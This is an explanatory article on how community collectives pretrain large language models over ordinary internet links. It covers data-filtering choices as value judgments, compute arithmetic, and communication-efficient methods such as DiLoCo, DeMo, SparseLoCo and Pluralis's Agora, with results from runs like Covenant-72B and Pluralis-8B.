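# Decentralized community pretraining as a route to AI models with independent values

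## Why a group would pretrain its own model

Decentralized community pretraining is an attempt to build a large language model from scratch on computers that have many different owners and communicate over the ordinary internet. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in making such a model. During this stage, a program with billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) learns to predict the text in a very large corpus. Large developers do this in data centers, on thousands of chips connected by very fast links. A collective (a group of people or institutions that pool compute, data or work) tries to get a similar result without a data center.

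Four organizations come up often in this field. Prime Intellect is a startup that trains openly released models and sells the same training tools to other companies. Fortune (2024) reported that it was founded to let anyone contribute compute, capital and code to jointly owned models. Nous Research runs Psyche, a network that coordinates training across scattered hardware through a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Pluralis Research is a lab that wants many participants to train, serve and own a model collectively. Covenant AI develops Templar for pretraining, Basilica for supplying compute and Grail for later training, according to its *Checkpoint-One*. It built these platforms on a blockchain network called Bittensor and announced its exit in April 2026, in a dispute over who really controls that network, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*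 (2026).

Groups pretrain their own models for different reasons. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* comes closest to an argument about values, meaning the regular leanings in a model's behavior, such as which requests it refuses and whose side it tends to take in a dispute. It argues that when only large corporations can afford to train models, those models will almost certainly follow a closed company's idea of "alignment", or how a model ought to behave. Pluralis argues mostly from ownership and economic power, though its founder, Alexander Long, also set out in 2024 to make an "uncensored" competitor to the big providers. Prime Intellect now talks mainly about businesses owning the models they depend on. A model with its own values is therefore the goal for some of these groups and closer to a by-product for others.

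### How developers make a model, and where they have to choose

Developers first collect and clean text, mostly from the web, and then pretrain a model on it. At the leading companies, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. When given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, because a list of questions is also a plausible document.

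At this stage, developers make a value choice when they decide which web pages count as good. Nobody can read a trillion words, so they filter by machine. For FineWeb-Edu, a prominent public corpus, developers had a Llama model from Meta grade sample pages from 0 to 5 against a written rubric. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades. The smaller model uses little enough compute to score the whole collection, so developers can drop every page below a cutoff, usually 3.

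Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reprint the rubric. It scores pages on how useful they would be for teaching children up to grade school, and it reserves the fifth point for pages "devoid of any non-educational or complex content". An excellent union leaflet or topology paper may therefore lose points. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to keep every fact and add none. Average scores rose on all three filters they tried, so the filters partly measure tone. Roughly 5 to 7 percent of the rewritten pages passed a cutoff that the originals had missed. One chatty review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76.

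Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) argue in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that filtering training text always involves a value judgment, and that no corpus is truly general-purpose. They rebuilt the filter OpenAI used to select web text for GPT-3, working from its published description. It was a simple classifier trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from random web text. They ran their copy on articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools, and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, got higher scores. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points above those about food.

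For Consilience, its 40-billion-parameter model, Nous Research instead chose broad web corpora over ones meant to raise test scores, because it wanted a base model "representative of the entirety of the creative output of humanity". It also planned to release a first version without the usual final phase of training on polished data, because it thought that phase might constrain the model's creativity.

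Training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the base model many requests paired with good answers, and it learns to respond in the same way. At this stage, they decide which requests the model should refuse. If the examples include a polite refusal whenever a user asks about a banned book, the finished model will tend to refuse such questions, even ones that aren't in the examples. People already use fine-tuning to change these decisions in other developers' models. *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024) lists among its existing uses the removal of political censorship and changes to the "safety profile" set by a base model's designers.

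In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers instead of copying examples, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a program that checks a sum or runs code. It may also be a second model that has learned which answers people like, and here the choice of values is obvious, because somebody picked those people and wrote their instructions. If a user describes chest pain and one grader favors "see a doctor" while another favors a frank list of likely causes, the models trained with them will eventually give different advice. Somebody also chooses the tasks when answers can be checked by a program, though values are harder to see in a task like arithmetic.

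### Why most groups start from someone else's weights

A group that dislikes these choices could pretrain its own model and make all of them itself, starting with which web pages to train on. Few groups do, because pretraining is expensive.

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Training a model takes roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens FLOP, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The factor is six because, for each token, each active parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) while the model makes its prediction, and about four more while the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameters. Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token, since some models send each token through only part of the network.

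Take a model with 10 billion parameters and a corpus of 1 trillion tokens:

10,000,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,000 × 6 = 6 × 10²², or 6e22 FLOP.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training it took about 6 × 10²² operations, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A processor that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need almost five years to do that many.

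Post-training by example takes much less compute than pretraining. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and 14.8 billion tokens of example-based post-training for Covenant AI's 72-billion-parameter model. The model is the same size in both stages, so by the formula pretraining took about 74 times as much compute. That comparison leaves out RL, which can take a great deal of compute. Even so, pretraining is clearly the more expensive stage, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

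So most groups start from a model that someone else has pretrained. Some developers publish open weights, which are parameters that anyone may download, whether or not the data and training code are public. SiliconANGLE's *Prime Intellect raises $130M at $1B valuation for its AI training platform* (2026) describes customizing such a model as common practice, and as the job for which Prime Intellect designed its platform. Customizing can take very little data. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from the output of a stronger model. Training on another model's output is called distillation.

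The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organizations, wants its members to train one shared base model and then let each partner adapt a copy. Its *Project Tapestry* promises partners that "Your values shape your model", which refers to fine-tuning and RL on the shared base.

This looks like a good option for a group that mainly objects to a model's refusals or manners, since spending millions of dollars on pretraining to fix its tone would be odd. But it has two drawbacks.

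The first reason is that a group that builds on someone else's model takes on choices it cannot inspect. Long (2025) complains in *A Third Path* that outsiders can neither see nor change the training data for Meta's Llama models. Further training may or may not be able to override what a model absorbed from that data. A later section covers the evidence on how values form.

The other catch is that a group can't count on getting the next model, though nobody can recall the weights it has already downloaded. Long argues that open-source AI depends on well-resourced companies giving away large models, and that outsiders have no part in developing the next one. Yann LeCun, who advises Project Tapestry, makes much the same complaint in AI Alliance's announcement, saying that open weights are everywhere but a small number of companies still control the data and design decisions behind them.

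In a release stop, those companies would no longer publish the weights of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) or of models close behind them. Groups that fine-tune would still have the last model they downloaded, but it would become outdated.

RL improves a model that already exists, so someone has to pretrain one first. If labs stopped releasing their models, the group or an ally would have to do it. Prime Intellect is more optimistic, arguing that pretraining concentrated frontier AI in a handful of labs and that RL breaks up that concentration, because companies can now train models on their own products and tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lends this some support, finding that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training.

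### Three degrees of independence

"Independent" can mean several things here, and projects that use the word often mean different ones. It helps to separate three degrees:

1. The group does its own post-training, on weights that another developer pretrained.
2. The group also makes its own base model.
3. The group's data, filters and graders also owe nothing to another developer's model.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 has the first degree. According to Epoch AI, the company trained it using RL with the help of more than 800 scattered machines, but the starting point was QwQ-32B, a model whose weights Alibaba had released. If companies stopped releasing weights, there would be no new starting points like that one. A group with the second degree could in principle carry on, because it knows how to make its own.

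The third degree is easy to miss, and many projects that pretrain from scratch fall short of it. A group can start with random weights and raw web pages and still adopt Meta's or Alibaba's standard for a good page through the filter that selects its data. Covenant-72B's makers trained their own base model, which gives it the second degree, but most of its text came from a public corpus called DCLM. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) explains that DCLM's filter was trained partly on instruction data written by a language model. FineWeb-Edu's filter also relies on Llama. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes building a similar filter for Arabic by having Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B grade 100,000 web pages.

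People can apply a grading rubric more strictly than a borrowed model does. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz gave the FineWeb-Edu rubric to human annotators, three for each of 100 pages. The annotators' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B, on a scale where a single point often decides whether a page is kept. The gap may well be smaller on ordinary pages, because the sample favored pages whose scores had changed most under Wikipedia-style rewriting. The annotators were also master's students from one course, not a representative sample of people.

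A group that trains on recent web pages may be unable to meet the third degree in the strict sense, because language models wrote some of those pages. It can at least avoid using another developer's model at every step it controls. That takes more work, because people have to do the grading or someone has to build a grader from scratch.

A model that a group pretrains independently of companies like Meta or Alibaba could still reflect the values of a few engineers rather than those of the whole group. In any training run, an organizing team picks the data, architecture and settings, and the contributors, who supply the machines, may have no say in these choices.

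If developers stopped releasing frontier weights, could collectives pretrain competitive models, and train them further with RL, so that the models had values of their own? This depends on whether a collective can make a capable model and whether the model's values would be the collective's. A collective could achieve one without the other. It might build a powerful model with a grader copied from a large company, or a model that is entirely its own but too weak for anyone to want.

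## Training copies of a model over ordinary internet links

The simplest way to train one model on many machines is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from different text. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, showing which way and how strongly to adjust that parameter to improve the model's predictions. The sites then average their gradients and apply the same average to every copy, so the copies stay identical, and repeat the process with the next batch of text.

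In a data center the averaging is quick. Over a home connection it takes far longer than the training itself. Epoch AI worked through the case of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, at 60 megabits per second (Mbps), a typical upload speed for consumers. At 32 bits per number, each site has to send 671 billion numbers and receive as many back:

2 × 671,000,000,000 × 32 bits ÷ 60,000,000 bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days.

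That covers a single update. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes roughly 235,000 updates, so the exchanges alone would take about 5,000 years. By the same arithmetic, a group willing to wait ten minutes per exchange could train a model of about 600 million parameters, 1/120 the size of Covenant-72B.

A group can't do much about home upload speeds, but its sites can exchange updates less often and send much less data each time.

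### Merging less often

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, took the first route. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, has two loops, one inside the other:

1. Every site starts from the same shared weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own text for a few hundred steps. These are the inner steps, and they use AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. (An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.)
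3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with. The result is its pseudo-gradient, which stands in for a gradient but covers hundreds of steps of training.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights. This is the outer step. Every site takes the new shared weights and the cycle starts again.

The second optimizer uses momentum, a running total of past updates in which older updates count for progressively less. If several merges in a row move a weight in the same direction, momentum moves it further. Douillard and colleagues also tried averaging without momentum, as older methods did, and the models were clearly worse.

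The main test of DiLoCo used a model with 150 million parameters, eight sites and 500 inner steps per merge. It measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism, with the same data and compute but 500 times as many exchanges, reached 15.30. A single site making eight times as many updates did better than both, at 14.72, but would have needed eight times as long.

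Merging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. Douillard and colleagues also sorted the text into clusters so that each site trained on a different kind of material, and the final model was about as good as one trained on a random split. A collective whose members bring their own text would need something like this to hold at larger scale.

Merging every 500 steps would cut the number of exchanges in the DeepSeek example from 235,000 to 470. At 8 days each, they would still take more than ten years.

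Prime Intellect reproduced DiLoCo on machines in three countries, with a model three times the size of the original, and then used the method to train INTELLECT-1. In that run, the sites merged their copies of the model every 100 steps instead of every step, and sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32, a technique called quantization. Together, these 100-fold and 4-fold reductions give the 400-fold reduction in communication that Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*.

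### Sending only the largest changes

Nous Research's optimizer DeMo, part of a family the company calls DisTrO, still has the sites exchange data after every step, but they send only a tiny part of what they have computed. It builds on the observation in *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) that most of what machines exchange in ordinary training is redundant.

Normally all sites share one momentum, because they average their gradients before updating it. In DeMo each site keeps its own and lets it drift apart from the others. At each step, a site does the following:

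1. It adds its new gradient to its local momentum.
2. It cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and applies a cosine transform to each block. JPEG image compression uses the same operation. It rewrites the 4,096 numbers as a sum of 4,096 wave patterns of different strengths.
3. It sends the few strongest patterns in each block, perhaps 8 or 16 of them.
4. It subtracts some or all of what it sent from its local momentum. Whatever it didn't send stays there and can build up until it is large enough to go out.

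The sites then average the patterns they receive, reverse the transform and update their weights. In the published algorithm, each weight moves by a fixed amount, up or down depending on the sign of the result.

The transform helps because each wave pattern covers a whole block. Without it, sending 8 numbers would change only 8 of the 4,096 weights, and Peng and colleagues found that models trained this way were worse. They also found that without the subtraction, each site kept picking nearly the same components at every step and rarely sent the rest. Subtracting a fifth of what a site had sent worked better than subtracting all of it.

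When DeMo trained a model with about 1 billion parameters, sending 16 patterns per block cut the data sent per step from 2,417 megabytes to 55, a 44-fold reduction. The model also scored slightly higher on three standard tests than one trained with AdamW. That comparison probably favors DeMo, because the AdamW run used a recommended learning rate (the size of each adjustment) rather than one tuned for the experiment. When Peng and colleagues tuned AdamW thoroughly on a smaller model, DeMo did worse than AdamW for the same number of updates.

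Sending 16 numbers out of 4,096 cuts the count of numbers by a factor of 256 but the amount of data by only a factor of 44, because a site also has to send the position of each pattern so that other sites know where to put it. The paper's figures work out to about 12 bytes per pattern sent, compared with 2 bytes per number in the AdamW run.

Downloads are harder to reduce than uploads. In ordinary averaging, machines can add up their gradients as they pass them along, so the total is no bigger than one gradient. But different sites pick different patterns, so each site generally has to collect everyone's list. In one example from Peng and colleagues, eight sites each send 32 patterns per block. Each site uploads 128 times fewer numbers than before but downloads only 16 times fewer, and the download saving shrinks with every site that joins. Peng and colleagues designed DeMo for a few data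 centers with fast internal links, rather than for thousands of homes.

### Doing both at once

SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, combines rare merges with small messages. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, describe it in a few equations. Call the shared weights θ, and call the weights at one site after its inner steps θ_site. The site also keeps a store e of changes that it has not yet sent. At each merge it computes:

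- Δ = θ − θ_site
- a = β × e + Δ
- s = Q(Top-k(a))
- new e = a − s

The first line is the pseudo-gradient, as in DiLoCo. The second adds the leftovers from earlier rounds, shrunk slightly by β, which is 0.95. In the third, Top-k keeps the k largest entries in each block of 4,096 and drops the others, and Q rounds the survivors to one of four values, which takes 2 bits. The last line stores whatever the site didn't send, including the rounding error. This is error feedback. Every site then makes the same update:

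new θ = θ − α × (average of s over all sites)

where α sets the size of the outer step.

For example, with a block of four entries and k = 1, and ignoring rounding, a site whose pseudo-gradient is (0.9, −0.1, 0.3, 0.05) sends 0.9 and stores (0, −0.1, 0.3, 0.05). In the next round the pseudo-gradient is (0.2, −0.1, 0.3, 0). Adding 0.95 times the store gives (0.2, −0.195, 0.585, 0.0475), so the site sends the third entry, 0.585. A modest change that repeats in the same direction is therefore sent after a short delay.

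Sarfi and colleagues first tried simply adding Top-k to DiLoCo, but it worked badly. They suspect that DiLoCo's outer momentum kept applying the few large entries that had already been sent. SparseLoCo therefore drops the outer momentum, and the store of unsent changes does much the same job. A side experiment supports this reading. DiLoCo ended at a loss (the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better) of 2.760 with its normal momentum and 2.868 without any outer momentum. A version in which each site kept its own momentum and deleted the largest entries after every merge ended at 2.761.

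Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods by training a 512-million-parameter model across eight sites on 10 billion tokens of text. Each total in the table is the message size multiplied by the number of exchanges.

| Method | Message per exchange | Exchanges | Total sent per site | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | about 2,490 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 512 MB | 163 | about 84 GB | 2.76 |
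| DeMo, 0.78% of values sent | 10 MB | 2,445 | about 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values sent | 17 MB | 163 | about 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of values sent | 5.5 MB | 163 | about 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training here while sending almost 900 times less data. Sending the largest entries of each update was essential, since sending the same share of entries chosen at random gave a loss of 2.98. Two bits per value worked as well as 32, but one bit severely degraded the model, giving a loss of 4.79. DeMo's cosine transform, which had helped when sites exchanged updates after every step, made SparseLoCo slightly worse.

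These rankings deserve some caution. Peng and colleagues found that DeMo beat DiLoCo at similar levels of compression, while Sarfi and colleagues found the reverse, so each team's own method won in its own tests. Both teams used small models, and the best settings for one method may depend on details that the other team had less reason to explore. The saving in data is much less open to dispute because it follows from counting bits.

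### How much Covenant-72B's machines had to send

Lidin and colleagues used SparseLoCo with 30 inner steps per merge and sent 64 of the 4,096 values in each block. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, since 12 bits are just enough to number 4,096 places:

64 × 14 bits ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter.

Each message is 146 times smaller than it would be with 32-bit numbers (32 divided by the unrounded figure of 0.21875), and 73 times smaller than with the 16-bit numbers that developers often use in practice. Six of every seven bits record positions. A more efficient code could shorten these, but even a perfect one would cut the message by only about a third, and Lidin and colleagues judged that such a code would add too much overhead.

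For a model with 72 billion parameters, the message is 15.75 billion bits, or about 2 gigabytes. A contributor with a 60 Mbps upload connection could send it in under four and a half minutes. Without compression, the upload would take more than ten hours.

Each contributor uploaded its messages as files to Cloudflare's cloud storage, and the others downloaded them from there instead of receiving them directly. Lidin and colleagues report that with 20 contributors, the maximum that counted in any round, a merge took 70 seconds on average, and no node downloaded faster than 500 Mbps or uploaded faster than 110 Mbps.

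Those numbers seem inconsistent if a node means one contributor. Uploading 15.75 billion bits at 110 Mbps takes 143 seconds, twice the reported time. Downloading the messages of 19 other contributors at 500 Mbps takes another 10 minutes.

The figures would fit much better if the limits applied to each graphics processor (GPU). Every contributor had at least eight GPUs and split the model across them, so each GPU could in principle fetch its own part. With eight times the bandwidth, the upload would take 18 seconds and the downloads 75, which is close to the reported time if the two partly overlap. But neither paper describes the limits that way. Sarfi and colleagues say the 70 seconds came from a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, and they give the speeds for "the test node", which most naturally means a whole contributor. They also report 12 seconds per merge for an 8-billion-parameter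 model with 15 contributors, but at Covenant-72B's compression the upload alone would take 16 seconds at 110 Mbps.

The 70-second figure may well be right, but the stated link speeds are doubtful. They matter because they make the run look possible on a good home connection. To fetch 19 messages in 70 seconds, a contributor would need more than 4,000 Mbps, which is ordinary for a rented server but very unusual for a house.

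### Time spent computing and time spent waiting

Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with INTELLECT-1 by the share of time that machines spent training rather than merging. INTELLECT-1's sites trained for about 38 minutes and merged for about 8.3 minutes, so they spent 82 percent of the time training. Covenant-72B's contributors trained for 20 minutes and merged for 70 seconds, a share of 94.5 percent. The 82 percent figure is for a period when 14 sites took part, and it is near the bottom of what INTELLECT-1 achieved, since Jaghouar and colleagues give a range of 83 to 96 percent for that run.

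Covenant-72B's result is still impressive, since the model is seven times larger than INTELLECT-1 and its contributors merged every 30 steps instead of every 100. But compression doesn't explain all of it. INTELLECT-1's sites summed their updates as they passed them along. If they used the usual ring, each site received a little under 20 gigabytes per merge. Each Covenant-72B contributor had to download about 37 gigabytes, because it needed a separate file from every other contributor. So Covenant-72B's machines apparently received about twice as much data in a seventh of the time, and faster links and storage must explain much of that difference. On a connection actually limited to 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up, merging would take over 12 minutes, and the machines would be training only about 62 percent of the time.

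A collective can also keep training while its sites exchange updates. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this by dividing the model into parts and merging them at different times. Epoch AI estimates that combining this schedule with infrequent merges and 4-bit numbers puts about 100 times less strain on the connection than ordinary data parallelism. It also estimates that the schedule could have let INTELLECT-1's organizers train a model about twice as large on the same links.

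Sarfi and colleagues tested merging a model in parts with SparseLoCo, splitting a 1-billion-parameter model into three and merging one part every five steps. The peak load on the connection fell to a third, and the loss was the same to three decimal places. The total amount of data sent doesn't change, so this mostly helps a site whose connection would otherwise sit idle between merges.

In ordinary training every chip moves in step with the others, so one slow or broken machine can hold up the entire run. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem, and *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents the design as a way to train across distant data centers with less bandwidth and more tolerance for faulty hardware. Google developed it for its own data centers, but collectives could use the same design because volunteers'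 machines drop out all the time. Methods like these make community training possible, but they don't give communities an advantage over large companies, which can use them too.

### What many copies cost in quality

A machine can be busy 95 percent of the time and still contribute less to training per hour than it would in a data center. The sites' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging the copies wastes some of the work, with more wasted as the number of sites grows.

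*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measures how DiLoCo behaves as models and the number of sites grow. Epoch AI interprets the results as showing that training across eight sites takes about 1.5 times as many operations as training at one site to produce an equally good model.

Going from one site to eight takes three doublings and requires 1.5 times as much compute, so each doubling multiplies the compute needed by about 1.145 (the cube root of 1.5). Going from one site to 10,000 takes a little over 13 doublings, which is how Epoch AI gets its figure of about six times as much compute. On the same curve, 20 sites, as in Covenant-72B, would require about 1.8 times as much.

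The figure for 20 sites is a fairly small extrapolation from the evidence. The figure for 10,000 is a guess, which Epoch AI itself calls naive, and the true figure could be much higher if some part of the method fails. The original DiLoCo experiments already hint at diminishing returns from adding sites. Going from 8 sites to 64 gave the model eight times as much data and compute but improved perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The model was small and had already trained on a lot of text, though, so it may have had little room to improve.

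SparseLoCo seems to reduce the harm that adding sites does to model quality, but not eliminate it. Sarfi and colleagues trained their 512-million-parameter model across 8, 16 and 32 sites, keeping the total amount of text fixed and merging the copies every 50 steps. DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.81 with 8 sites to 2.87 with 16 and 2.93 with 32. SparseLoCo's loss, at the best setting for each case, rose from 2.78 to 2.80 and 2.88. Ordinary training stayed at 2.69.

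The best results in that test came from sending 6 to 25 percent of the values, while Covenant-72B's contributors sent 1.56 percent. At 1.56 percent with 16 sites, SparseLoCo was slightly better than DiLoCo when the sites merged every 15 steps (2.76 against 2.77) and clearly worse when they merged every 50 (2.92 against 2.87). Covenant-72B merged every 30 steps, so it may have lost some quality by sending so little, but nobody has run the comparison on a model that large.

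SparseLoCo may degrade larger models less. With 16 sites and 50 steps between merges, a 2-billion-parameter model ended at 2.36 under SparseLoCo and 2.34 under ordinary training, a gap of 0.02 compared with 0.11 for the smaller model. The larger model also trained on about four times as much text, so its size may not be the whole explanation, but the result is encouraging for training large models this way.

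The evidence is thin for models above a few billion parameters. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes DiLoCoX, a variant whose developers partly trained a 107-billion-parameter model over 1,000 Mbps links. They report a 357-fold speedup over ordinary data parallelism with negligible harm to training, but a partial run can't show whether small harms add up over a full one. Covenant-72B was trained to completion, but Lidin and colleagues didn't train a second copy in a data center for comparison, which would have been extremely expensive. They report that progress began to level off late in the run, and that reducing the outer step size α from 1 to 0.65 helped.

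A collective with a few dozen well-connected sites could probably make up the penalty by training for longer, perhaps twice as long. Nobody really knows whether thousands of sites could do the same. If every site had to fetch a message from every other, downloads would become a serious problem long before 10,000 sites. With that many, each site would download about 20 terabytes per merge at Covenant-72B's settings. Hewa Koneputugodage's *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes work at Pluralis on one way around this, in which each site exchanges updates with only some of the others and keeps training during part of the exchange.

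None of these methods reduces the memory a contributor needs. In data parallelism, each site must hold a full copy of the model, along with the extra numbers the optimizer keeps for every parameter. For Covenant-72B, that meant at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 data-center GPUs per contributor, so someone with a single gaming card couldn't have joined, even with a fast internet connection.

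## Splitting one model among many contributors

Each Covenant-72B contributor needed eight B200 GPUs, which together rent for about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. He argues that almost no one can join on those terms. Cruz works at Macrocosmos, which is building a competing system, but the memory requirement is real and grows with model size.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers among machines, so each contributor only needs memory for one slice. The first machine runs the first few layers on a piece of text and passes on its activations, a list of numbers for each token. The next machine runs the next few layers, and so on. The last machine compares the model's predictions with the real text, and gradients travel back through the chain so that each machine can adjust its own layers. In Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model that Pluralis trained this way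 in 2026, a contributor's slice held about 900 million parameters.

The drawback is that the machines have to communicate about every piece of text, whereas Covenant-72B's contributors could train alone for 20 minutes at a time. Pluralis-8B reads sequences of 4,096 tokens and uses 5,120 numbers per token, so at 32 bits per number each handover would take:

4,096 × 5,120 × 32 bits ≈ 671 million bits.

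A 200 Mbps connection needs about 3.4 seconds to send that much data. A typical contributor's GPU took less than 0.3 seconds to do its share of the computing, so it would have spent most of its time waiting.

### Compressing the activations

Pluralis's training system, Agora, cuts this traffic about a hundredfold. Each layer adds to the 5,120 numbers for a token instead of replacing them, and Agora achieves the reduction by restricting what a layer can add (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *Agora*, 2026).

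A fly in a room needs three numbers to describe its position, but an ant on the floor needs only two, because everyone knows how high the floor is. Agora similarly lets the layers move a token's numbers in only about 51 directions out of a possible 5,120, and it uses the same 51 for every layer whose output has to cross to another machine. Call the activations X, the shared directions U, and the fixed starting point for each token F, which both machines already know. Then:

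- the sender transmits C = (X − F) × U, which is 51 numbers per token
- the receiver computes X = F + C × Uᵀ, which restores all 5,120

The receiver gets back exactly what the sender had, and the handover takes about 0.03 seconds instead of 3.4.

Pluralis's method loses no data between machines, but it gives the layers less freedom to learn, which seems to make the model worse. In *ResBM*, Aboudib, Brady and colleagues (2026) trained a model with the layout of Pluralis-8B on 11 billion tokens, with and without compression. The final loss was about 0.19 higher with Pluralis's method than without compression, which means a perplexity about 21 percent higher. With their own method, ResBM, the loss was about 0.15 higher. ResBM leaves the layers unrestricted and adds a small trained compressor wherever the model crosses from one machine to the next.

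Aboudib and colleagues also work at Macrocosmos, so they have a reason to find fault with Pluralis's method. They trained each setup only once and compared models after equal time rather than equal amounts of text, so part of the gap may come from the compressed models running more slowly. Still, they found that compression also worsened results for their own method, ResBM. In their tests with 2 and 3.5 billion parameters and at least eight machines in the chain, ResBM's gap stayed at 0.24 to 0.30, while the gap for Pluralis's method grew to between 0.40 and 0.45. Nobody has shown whether the gap for Pluralis's method would keep growing over a full-length run.

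A group that wants to fine-tune an existing open model can't use Agora's method directly, because developers have to build the restriction in from the start. Common ways of saving memory don't reduce the traffic between machines either. For example, a group can train *low-rank adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights, and leave the rest of the model unchanged, but the machines still have to send full activations to one another, according to *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026). Pluralis reports that a newer method, which masks part of the activations, matches uncompressed training at more than 40 times the speed on links of about 200 Mbps.

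### How Agora copes with machines that leave

If one machine in a simple chain disappears, everything stops. Agora therefore keeps several copies of each slice, which it calls a stage, and separates the computing from the coordination. *Workers* have GPUs and each hold one stage. *Trainers* have no GPU and no weights, and they send text through the workers:

1. A trainer sends a sequence to a worker in the first stage and gets activations back.
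2. It forwards them to a worker in the second stage, and continues through all seven.
3. The last worker computes the loss, and the trainer passes gradients back through the same workers in reverse order.
4. Each worker saves up the gradients for its own layers. Once the workers in its stage have together processed 2,048 sequences, it updates its weights.

Trainers send more work to faster workers and skip any that stop responding. They also keep all the activations passed between workers, so a worker doesn't have to store anything between the forward and backward passes. Instead, it recomputes what it needs, which takes extra computation but saves memory.

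Crashes on the backward trip are harder to handle. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) reports that SWARM, an earlier system that Agora resembles, has to redo the whole chain after such a crash. The paper's alternative replaces the crashed machine with a spare, and it reports training times up to 45 percent shorter than SWARM's when machines were spread across ten locations and many of them left. Agora can also switch to another worker, but avoids this because the copies of a stage differ slightly. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, choosing workers freely for the backward trip left the loss about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps than using the same workers both ways.

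To keep the copies similar, the workers in each stage average 5 percent of their weights every 20 steps, taking a different 5 percent each time, so every weight gets averaged once in 400 steps. Training continues during the averaging, so the worker's weights have changed by the time an average arrives. Suppose a worker sends a weight of 1.00, the average comes back as 0.98, and the weight has meanwhile moved to 1.03. Agora adds the difference between the average and the weight that was sent, −0.02, to the current weight and gets 1.01, which keeps the progress the worker made in between.

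New workers start with an out-of-date copy of their stage. For 400 steps they only receive averages, and for another 100 they process text without affecting anyone else's weights. At the speed of the Pluralis-8B run, this takes about seven hours.

### What happened in the Pluralis-8B run

Pluralis trained the model for 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026, on 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. After the first 5,000 steps, it opened the run to outside machines. In total, 176 operators contributed 330 nodes, with 669 joins and 607 departures. Pluralis allowed about 60 nodes at a time, so the average stay was roughly three days. Throughput settled at about 170,000 tokens per second.

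The run was permissionless, so any machine that met the technical requirements could apply. Each machine needed at least 80 gigabytes of RAM, a 200 Mbps download speed, a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds, and a GPU from an approved list with at least 24 gigabytes of memory. A well-equipped gaming computer could qualify, and 55 percent of the nodes used gaming cards, either the RTX 4090 or 5090. But the median node had 504 gigabytes of RAM, far more than people have at home, so many of these cards were probably in rented or professional servers.

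More people wanted to join than Pluralis could take. It received requests from 612 internet addresses and admitted only 208 of them, after a median wait of 5.8 hours.

Avraham and colleagues report reaching 63 percent of the efficiency of a centralized baseline, a Llama model of similar size trained on H100 data-center GPUs. They measure efficiency as tokens processed per unit of rated computing power, so a collective would need about 1.6 times as much rated hardware to train at the same speed. The measure excludes any loss of model quality from compression.

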